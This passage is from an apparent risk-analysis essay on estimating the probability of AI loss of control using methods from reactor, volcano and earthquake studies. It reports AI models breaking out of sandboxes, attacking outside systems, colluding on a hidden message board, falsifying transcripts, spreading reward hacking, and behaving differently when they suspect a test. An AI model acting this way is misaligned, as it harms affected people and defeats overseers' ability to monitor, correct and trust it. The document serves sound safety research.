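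Their best method has a language model search the dataset for harmful patterns and rate how strongly and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the misbehaviour appeared in other models and how common it was in the model being studied before training. The team fitted the formula to 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets.

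Given one case in which misbehaviour increased and one in which it did not, the method rated the first as riskier 80% of the time. Leading language models that read a sample of the data did so between 48% and 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The method's Brier score was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always gave that probability would have scored about 0.17. The skill score, which Aspinall and Wadge used for the Montserrat forecasts, is therefore about 0.2. This is a modest improvement over the constant forecast, but the method's probabilities also matched the observed frequencies well.

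Of the work described here, these forecasts come closest to what a usable theory must provide, but they cover only short fine-tuning runs with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may differ from what it does in longer conversations. Their method works by finding bad patterns in the data, so it might miss a misaligned goal that arose from ordinary data.

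Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead used a model's internal activity to forecast the effects of training. They averaged that activity while the model read the training data, added the average to its activity while it answered questions, and took the answers as the forecast. The datasets seemed harmless but contained hidden signals that changed the model's preferences. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

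| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang and colleagues chose the best result from a range of settings, which may make the method look better than it would in real use. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

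### What scaling laws can predict

Loss is much easier to predict than misalignment. Developers train a series of small models and plot the loss against the computing power *C* that each one used. The points usually lie close to a curve of the form

*L* = *E* + *a*/*C*ᵇ,

where the developers choose *E*, *a* and *b* to fit the data. Suppose that the loss above *E* is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 for three models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before. The next model should then have a loss of about 0.51 above *E*. OpenAI used this kind of curve to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from much smaller models.

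Such scaling laws were useful before anyone could fully explain them, much as Rougier and colleagues could estimate the rate of super-eruptions with hardly any physics. But loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it barely changes if a model behaves differently in one situation in a million, even if that situation is a chance to seize power.

Researchers could instead try to plot misbehaviour against model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found more emergent misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. But if they had tested only the models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, they would have found no significant effect to extrapolate to larger ones.

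### Is such a theory possible?

The best reason for optimism is that researchers can repeat the event they want to predict. A laboratory can train a small model a thousand times, change one thing and count the results, whereas nobody can rerun the history of a volcano. The theory also would not have to follow every parameter. Astronomers can calculate an average impact rate without knowing where each asteroid will be in a million years. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset affected the outcome more than the model or the kind of misbehaviour did, and developers can inspect their data before training. Even a rough theory would improve on the personal judgement behind Carlsmith's six steps.

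The main obstacle is knowing which trained models have misaligned goals. A capable scheming model would give the same answers in tests as an honest one, so researchers would record it as aligned, and a theory fitted to their records would contain the same mistake. This is already a practical problem. One of the researchers who trained Anthropic's reward-seeking model wrote that ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed its misalignment, even though the team knew what they had trained it to do.

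Repeating training runs also helps least with the most dangerous models. Small models are cheap to train many times, but they may not plan well enough to scheme. Developers train their largest models only once or a few times, often with new methods. If 100 runs of a model produced no schemers, the rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule for empty records. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs and a reliable way to recognise a schemer.

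A theory of common, visible misbehaviour therefore seems achievable, and the forecasts by Chen and colleagues are a start. A theory of hidden goals needs a measure of goals that does not rely on the model's behaviour when it may be under test. Researchers could develop one by secretly giving some models a hidden goal and asking another team to identify those models. Højmark and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test by checking their measure on models trained to please a particular authority, but those models had no reason to hide what they were doing.

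## Whether tests and use of AI systems could supply failure rates

Engineers who estimated the risk of a meltdown could count how often pumps had failed, so they did not need a theory of why pumps break. AI developers could likewise count how often their systems misbehave without first working out what goals training has produced. Tests and a few serious incidents already provide such counts. But these counts may be less reliable than those for pumps, because an AI system may behave differently in a test, while a pump works no better during an inspection. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system can also fail in ways that hide the error, whereas engineers usually notice when a pump stops.

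### From a harmful attempt to lasting loss of control

An event tree for AI loss of control could start from any situation in which a system has an opportunity to do serious harm. The system may attempt it. Monitors and staff may miss the attempt, or notice it too late to stop it. After that, people may never regain control. The expected number of lasting losses of control per year is

opportunities per year × P(attempt) × P(not stopped) × P(no recovery),

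where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Link | Evidence available now |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | Records of use, if the developer kept them |
| Attempt | Many tests and several incidents |
| Not detected | Tests of monitors and a few incidents |
| Not stopped in time | A few incidents |
| No recovery | None |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows a similar chain but rates the links in words. For example, the company considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If one reader takes this phrase to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%, their final results will differ by a factor of ten.

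### What a clean record can show

If a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rule for empty records, with tests in place of years.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but a record without failures alone cannot show that.

People use AI systems so often that even a low upper limit on the failure rate allows many failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while language models in public use process billions every day.

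| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

To be 95% confident that a billion uses had less than a 5% chance of even one failure, a developer would need about 58 billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to be independent. If 1,000 tests are 20 scenarios in different words, they may provide little more evidence than 20 tests would, and 20 tests without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 14%.

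Failures found in testing help to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Suppose that 10,000 tests produce many kinds of failure, 12 of which appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimator gives a chance of about 12 in 10,000 that the next test will reveal a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary limit becomes unreliable when a developer checks it after every test and stops at the first good result, because that result will often come from a lucky run.

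On records of real coding agents, the new limits were tighter than those from the standard formula. But the new limits count every new kind of failure equally, whether the agent deletes one file or starts an attack. The tests must also have the same mix of tasks as real use, or differ from it in a way the developer knows and can correct for.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that almost always refuses a request may still give a harmful answer once in a million attempts. The team measured this probability for each request they tested, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

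Their method uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate rare floods from short records. If *p* is the probability for the worst of *n* requests, then −ln *p* should shrink by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The team fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and extended it to larger *n*. The hypothetical example below uses a factor of 0.75. The first two rows are measurements and the other two are forecasts.

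| Requests | −ln *p* | Chance that the worst request produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

The team tried the method on four Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most extreme ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

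Jones and colleagues also forecast whether models would take actions that gain power, which is closer to loss of control. Their forecasts extended up to a thousandfold beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would require a millionfold extension. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. If a model misbehaves only in situations that the tests never include, the results contain no trend to extend.

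### One model, several failure rates

Some misbehaviour is common enough to count directly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from a test in which Anthropic weakened a sandbox, the closed environment a model works in. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

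Other tests of Mythos 5 gave different rates. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

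In a separate incident, Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise that a contractor had connected to the internet by mistake. It uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that resembled this and other incidents.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox | 39% | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5) |
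| UK AISI's hacking exercise | 21% | – |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | about 80% | about 30% (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5) |

The tests counted different actions, so none of these is simply the model's failure rate. With only 43 runs, the 21% is also compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 36%. To predict failures in real use, an analyst would have to add up

P(situation) × P(misbehaviour in that situation)

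over all the situations a model might meet. Suppose that an exercise like the last one comes up once in 100,000 tasks. At a rate of 80%, the model would do serious harm in one task in 125,000. If such exercises come up once in 10 million tasks, the answer is one in 12.5 million. Testing can measure the 80%, but only records of use can provide the other number.

The list of situations can also be incomplete, as it was in the early reactor studies. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real.

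Even with good records, analysts have to decide what to divide the number of failures by. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which a model had broken into outside systems, or one in 23,500. After discovering a seventh, it scanned some 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources and found nothing else as serious, which gives a rate of one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, presumably because most runs in the larger set gave the model little chance to attack anyone. Virologists faced the same choice when they counted infections per laboratory or per person. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers who do not record exposure from the beginning may be unable to recover it later.

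### When a model suspects a test

Test results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes this doubtful. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a system that can deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless during testing and act differently afterwards. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

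A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would otherwise. But suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in 3% of all runs, all its failures occur in the 4% of runs in which it suspects nothing, so its failure rate in those runs is 75%. A clean record would also be less informative. Out of 10,000 clean tests, only 400 would show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper limit on its failure rate in such runs would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%.

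The real effect of recognising a test may be smaller. When researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research edited a model's written reasoning in 2025 to remove its remarks about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. If the effect were the same for every model, evaluators could correct for it by roughly doubling the measured rate, but it could be very different in a model that is better at recognising tests.

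Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed those choices. Without this information, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 39% to 3% in the sandbox test came from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on the same question about newer models that behaved better than Mythos 5 in their investigations.

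Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is, if it does things in a simulation that it would never do to real people. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

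More realistic tests can help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The models did little better than chance at telling these tests from real use. Developers have since replaced the models tested in April, and newer models may recognize such tests.

### Detection and correction

Developers can measure how well monitors work by running them on past incidents. Anthropic did this with three of its own incidents. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, and the filters in a coding product would have blocked two. Two out of three is compatible with a true success rate from 9% to 99%.

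Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the target was simulated. The same mistake contributed to the attack and would have defeated a safeguard against it, so the monitor's average miss rate understates the risk.

The useful measurement for correction is how long it takes to stop a misbehaving AI system. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If analysts had these times for a few hundred incidents, they could estimate how often an attack would finish before anyone stopped it.

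Those estimates could soon be out of date. Rein thinks current systems are still fairly bad at concealing what they do, which has made the recent incidents easier to notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### The Hugging Face attack as a near miss

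In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic grader worked.

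A precursor analysis of the attack, like those for reactors, would start by identifying which safeguards failed and which held. The isolation clearly failed, but it is less clear what ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR did not know why. If a safeguard stopped them, the analyst needs to know how often that safeguard fails. If the runs reached a time limit, a longer limit might have let the attack continue. These two explanations could lead to very different estimates of the probability of something worse.

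The records are also less reliable than a maintenance log. METR's data lacked a small share of the messages and activity, and its investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The attacking agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed the grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

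The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. The investigations would establish which safeguards were active and whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances. A precursor analysis needs much the same information.

Analysts must also decide whether the attack counts as one failure or 700, just as they must decide whether the three reactors at Fukushima count as one failure or three. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 3.5% chance of joining, nearly every evaluation would produce between 650 and 750 attackers. If agents joined because others had joined, most evaluations might produce no attackers and a few might produce thousands, with the same average. The second pattern would be much harder to prepare for.

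### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments on teams of agents support the second pattern. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents received programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

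Vaid found that the early difference came from a single sentence in the instructions for teams, a promise that agents' code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. A cheating rate that one sentence can raise from 7% to 44% is hard to use as a constant in a fault tree.

Agents also influenced each other. Among those that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If two agents each had an independent 2% chance of cheating, both would cheat 0.04% of the time. If the second agent's chance rose to 44% once the first had cheated, both would cheat 0.88% of the time, or 22 times as often.

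Cheating on a programming test is far less serious than trying to escape human control, and more dangerous behaviour may not spread as easily. But the result is a reason for caution about multiplying two agents' failure rates when one is used to check the other.

### Are the early links enough?

Failure rates for the early links could be useful even if nobody can measure the rate for the last one. American regulators kept using reactor studies to compare designs after they had stopped trusting the studies' estimates of total risk. Similarly, a developer could find out which of two monitors misses fewer staged attempts, or whether a new model leaves its sandbox more often than the old one.

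Analysts could also check the measured probabilities of the early steps toward a catastrophe against the number of close calls, as they do with event trees for reactors. Suppose that AI systems have a million opportunities for serious harm each year, attempt it in 3% of them, and avoid being stopped in 1% of those attempts. Investigators should then find about 300 uncontrolled incidents a year.

Counting these incidents is much less useful for estimating the chance that people never recover from one. After ten years, people would have recovered from 3,000 incidents. By the rule of three, the chance of no recovery is then below 1 in 1,000 per incident. At 300 incidents per year, that still allows up to 0.3 lasting losses of control per year. Applying the rule to ten years without a lasting loss gives the same annual limit, 3/10, without any incident data. If there had been 100 times as many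 incidents, the limit per incident would be 100 times lower, but the annual limit would not change.

Analysts could try ranking incidents by how hard recovery was and extending the trend to ones where recovery is impossible, as volcanologists extended their curve from smaller eruptions to super-eruptions. This would work only if the worst incidents arose in the same way as the milder ones. An AI system capable enough to prevent recovery might differ from every system in the record.

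The early links could also limit the total by themselves if their probabilities were low enough. With a million opportunities a year, a developer could keep the expected number of lasting losses below 0.0001 per year by showing that fewer than one opportunity in 10 billion led to an attempt that nobody stopped. Testing this directly would take 30 billion clean trials. If attempts and failures to stop them were independent, the developer could instead show that each had a probability below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean trials for each.

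Breaking the event into parts would therefore remove the need for almost all of the testing, as it did for reactors, but current models attempt harm at far higher rates than these in the most difficult tests. The reduction in testing also requires monitors to catch real attempts as reliably as staged ones, and one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the attack that worried the company most.

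## Chance and ignorance in a probability of AI loss of control

A forecaster who gives AI loss of control a probability of 10% is combining chance with ignorance. Forecasters can treat some of the uncertainty as aleatory, meaning that it comes from events that could go either way. The same training method can produce a misaligned model with one random seed but not with another, a contractor may connect a test network to the internet by mistake, and a company may skip a safety check to meet a deadline. The rest of the uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing whether current methods tend to produce capable systems with dangerous aims. The methods either have that tendency or do not, and research could show which.

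Touzet and colleagues think that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, partly because there is little historical data. They expect this to remain true if companies keep developing AI as they do now.

### Three ways to arrive at 10%

If training methods are "unsound" when they tend to produce dangerous aims, the probability of loss of control is

P(loss) = P(unsound) × P(loss, if unsound) + P(sound) × P(loss, if sound).

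Very different inputs can give the same total. The figures below come from a reader's example about drawing balls from urns, posted in an online discussion of Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). The three forecasters are invented.

| Forecaster | Chance that methods are unsound | Risk if unsound | Risk if sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 50% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Emil | 50% | 19% | 1% | 10% |
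| Farah | 10% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

Dina thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on chance, so learning whether the methods are sound would hardly change Dina's estimate. Farah thinks the methods almost entirely determine the outcome, so the same discovery would move Farah's estimate to 99.1% or 0.1%.

### Where chance ends and ignorance begins

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen leave the choice between aleatory and epistemic to the person who builds the model, so two people can classify the same uncertainty about AI differently. An outsider may treat the result of a training run with a new seed as chance, but a developer who can afford the run can find out the result, because the program, the seed and the data almost completely determine it. Outsiders may also treat whether a company will release a model as chance when its managers have already decided. *The frame problem in quantitative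 practice* (2026) describes the boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as a decision about where to stop refining the model.

That decision affects what analysts report. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of methods for estimating earthquake risk, compares two models of the same place. One treats earthquakes as random events spread across a region, while the other contains individual faults whose number, position and stress nobody knows. Both give about the same average risk, because geologists know equally little in either case. But the fault model attributes much more of the uncertainty to ignorance, so its range of possible risks is wider and its median is different.

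Bayesian statisticians reply that the classification doesn't matter for a single decision. In their view, all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic, and a rational person would bet the same way on the die under the cup as on the next throw. Training slides from the NRC present this view and add that models of chance are still useful because they let analysts apply what they know about the underlying process. If a government must decide today whether to allow one release, without learning more first, Dina's 10% and Farah's 10% justify the same decision.

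### The same risk this year, a different risk over 30 years

The difference between chance and ignorance matters when a decision covers several years. Suppose one technology has a known 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. For another, there is a 10% chance that the annual risk is 10% and a 90% chance that it is zero. Both have a 1% risk in the first year.

Over 30 years, the known risk comes to 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰) and the uncertain risk to 9.6% (0.1 × (1 − 0.9³⁰)). The uncertain risk could never exceed 10%, however long people used the technology, because there is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless.

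Ten years without a disaster would not change a risk that people already knew to be 1%. But the chance that the uncertain technology is dangerous would fall from 10% to

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9) = 3.7%,

which makes the next year's risk about 0.4%.

| Years without a disaster | Known risk in the next year | Uncertain risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.37% |
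| 20 | 1% | 0.13% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.05% |

A disaster that people survived would leave the known risk at 1%, but it would prove that the uncertain technology was dangerous and raise the estimate of its annual risk to 10%.

Research is therefore worth more when the risk comes from ignorance. Suppose that a year's use of either technology brings benefits equal to 3% of the harm a disaster would do. The expected net gain from the first year is then 2% for both. If a test could reveal whether the uncertain technology was dangerous, people would use that technology only if it was harmless, and the expected gain would rise to 0.9 × 3%, or 2.7%. Such a test would not help with the other technology, because its risk is already known.

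The National Academies add that possible changes in an estimate can justify caution now. If engineers do not expect the estimated earthquake risk at a site to change during a building's life, they should design for the current average. If it may change, they should allow for that, because strengthening a finished building is expensive, while a lower estimate would save them little. Similarly, a government might hesitate to let hospitals and power grids depend on AI systems that it would have to remove if the estimated risk rose.

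### Safe years with weaker systems

Ten safe years are strong evidence only if unsound methods would probably have caused a disaster in that time. They might not have, because a system with dangerous aims may be too weak to do great harm, or may behave well until it is strong enough to succeed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the methods are unsound. Unsound methods have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year while systems are weak and a 10% chance once they are strong, and sound methods never cause one. Ten safe years with weak systems lower the chance that the methods are unsound only to 9.9%. When strong systems arrive, the risk of disaster in the next year is 0.99%, compared with 1% without the ten safe years. Jackson and colleagues warn that continuous improvements in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm, so an old safety record may quickly lose its value.

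Misbehaviour by weak systems can still be informative. If unsound methods had a 60% chance of leading to a serious break-out by now and sound methods had a 20% chance, one break-out would raise a 10% probability that the methods are unsound to 25%. How much the attack on Hugging Face should change anyone's estimate depends on two percentages like these, and nobody has measured them.

### Ignorance shared by every system

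A flawed training method, like a flawed reactor design, affects every system built with it. Suppose each developer's system has a 10% chance of escaping control. The table compares developers whose systems fail independently with developers who share a training method, so that either all their systems escape or none do.

| Developers | Independent: at least one fails | Independent: all fail | Shared method: all fail |
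|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10% |

With 20 developers, the expected number of failures is two in either case. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the shared method is safer, because there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong. But if people could use safe systems to contain an unsafe one, the shared method is far more dangerous, because when it fails they have no safe systems left. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since their methods are similar but not identical.

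For the same reason, if a thousand copies of one model run safely for a year, they mostly show how that model behaves in different situations. They are not a thousand independent tests of the method that produced it.

Reactor analysts deal with a milder form of this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance NUREG-1855 explains that identical pumps share the same uncertainty about their failure rate, so analysts should give them all the same rate in each run of a simulation. If analysts draw a separate rate for each pump, they will underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty about it.

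Suppose an AI monitor is equally likely to have a miss rate of 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, so an analyst who multiplied averages would expect two monitors with the same miss rate to both miss an attack 1% of the time. The correct figure is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², or 1.8%. For five monitors, multiplying the averages gives an answer about 12 times too low.

This error is different from overlooking a common-cause failure, such as bad fuel that stops two generators on the same night. Here the monitors fail independently of each other, but the analyst is too optimistic about all of them. NUREG-1855 tells analysts to allow for both problems.

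### Does spreading the uncertainty lower the risk?

Bates argued that forecasters overestimate AI risk because they multiply single figures for steps they are very unsure about. Bates surveyed 42 people, recruited mainly through online forums where AI risk is often discussed. They estimated the probabilities of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, leading from the invention of human-level AI to a permanent loss of human power. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and Bates's headline figure, a kind of average of the products, was 1.6%.

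The effect behind this result is real. A very low answer lowers a product of probabilities more than a very high answer can raise it, because no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose a disaster requires four independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | How often this happens | Product of the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 65.6% |
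| 3 | 25% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.81% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.09% |
| 0 | 6.25% | 0.01% |

The median product is 0.81%, but the mean is exactly 6.25%, the same as multiplying four probabilities of 50%. If the steps are independent and the average probability for each step stays the same, greater uncertainty about each step lowers the median risk and leaves the mean unchanged.

For a bet or any other single decision, the mean is the right figure. As one of Bates's readers pointed out, if the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the probability of disaster is 18%. Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why nobody has found alien civilisations, a problem in which the mean can mislead. If a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but finding none would be unsurprising. That average is a number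 of civilisations, whereas an average of probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is to be right, is the probability of the event itself.

The mean of Bates's products was 9.65%. Bates got the 1.6% by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. Some forecasters pool opinions this way, but the overall probability that the simulation implies must be higher than 1.6%. According to another reader, the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated cases, and those cases alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

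The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% also came from the method of averaging. The typical answers behind the 18.7% were geometric means of odds. When a reader asked for the product of the ordinary averages, Bates got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean. Spreading the uncertainty had therefore made hardly any difference to the mean, as in the four-step example.

As with Carlsmith's steps, links between the steps could make the true mean higher. In the four-step example, they could raise it from 6.25% to as much as 33%. Bates's simulation excluded such links by mixing answers from different people. Five people in the survey gave more than one answer below 10%, whereas Bates would have expected about one if the answers were unrelated. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It is also sensitive to a few very low answers. Leaving out the lowest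 tenth raised the 1.6% figure to about 7%.

Spreading the uncertainty can instead raise the median if the analyst describes the problem differently. Suppose that a catastrophe happens unless four safeguards all work, and that each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of working. The mean risk is then 93.75%, the same as if each chance were fixed at 50%, but the median rises to 99.2%. For earthquakes, the National Academies found that the median depends on how much uncertainty the analyst attributes to ignorance, while the mean does not. Deng (2018) notes that reactor analysts often prefer the mean, which usually lies towards the upper end of the range.

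Bates replied that any single figure hides the spread of possible risks, and that this spread can affect what people should do. For example, a buyer might hear that houses in one area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If the risk is 50% for houses wired by one careless electrician and 1% for the rest, the buyer should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. Bates therefore recommended more research into whether the risk from AI is high or low, especially into whether people could contain a power-seeking system.

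This is a good reason to study the spread, but a wide spread does not make prevention hopeless. Farah thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the methods are sound. Other precautions would therefore achieve little if nobody could change the methods. But developers choose how they train AI systems, and replacing unsound methods could remove nearly all of Farah's 10%.

### Single figures, ranges and imprecise probabilities

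A single probability is enough for one immediate decision, but it does not show how the estimate would change with new evidence. Forecasters can show this by giving several possible frequencies with a probability for each, as Kaplan and Garrick advised. For example, instead of "1% a year", a forecaster could write "a 10% chance that the annual risk is 10%, and otherwise none", which is hardly longer and lets readers work out how ten safe years would change the estimate.

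When there are many possible frequencies, analysts can publish a curve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for the expected annual damage in nine scenarios at three levels of AI capability. In almost every scenario, the curve became wider and flatter as capability rose, with more weight on very large losses. The wider curves reflect the experts' greater uncertainty about the more capable systems, which an average alone would not show.

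A curve still requires a probability for every possible frequency, and people who know very little may have no good reason to prefer one curve over another. According to *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, many engineers now think that probability theory suits variation but that ignorance may need a different method, although others disagree. Aven and Zio (2011) list several alternatives, including imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley developed.

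An imprecise probability has a lower and an upper bound and no central value. The bounds can be understood as betting prices for a ticket that pays $1 if people lose control of AI. Someone whose bounds are 1% and 20% would buy the ticket for less than 1 cent and sell it for more than 20 cents, but would not trade at any price in between. A 90% range taken from a probability distribution may look similar, but the distribution also has a mean, which gives a single fair price for the ticket.

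Imprecise probabilities represent ignorance more accurately than a single number does, but they are less helpful for decisions. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk and costs 5% of the potential loss. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is 10%, but bounds of 1% and 20% do not determine whether it is. The decision-maker needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case within the bounds, and choosing that rule is a judgement about caution as much as about the evidence.

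Wide bounds can also stay wide as evidence arrives. Suppose that, in the 30-year example, the chance that the technology is dangerous is between 1% and 50%. The first year's risk is then between 0.1% and 5%. After ten safe years, the next year's risk is between 0.035% and 2.6%. Both bounds have fallen, but the upper one is about 74 times the lower one, compared with 50 times at the start. If the original bounds on the chance that the technology is dangerous had been 0% and 100%, no number of safe years would have changed them.

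The National Academies suggested showing disagreement about earthquake risk more simply, by publishing the mean risk that each expert calculates. This mean does not depend on how the expert divides chance from ignorance. The differences between the experts' means also give a rough idea of how far the overall estimate might move if new evidence proved one expert right. The AI equivalent would be to publish each forecaster's probability for the same event and period, along with the probability each gives to the methods being unsound.

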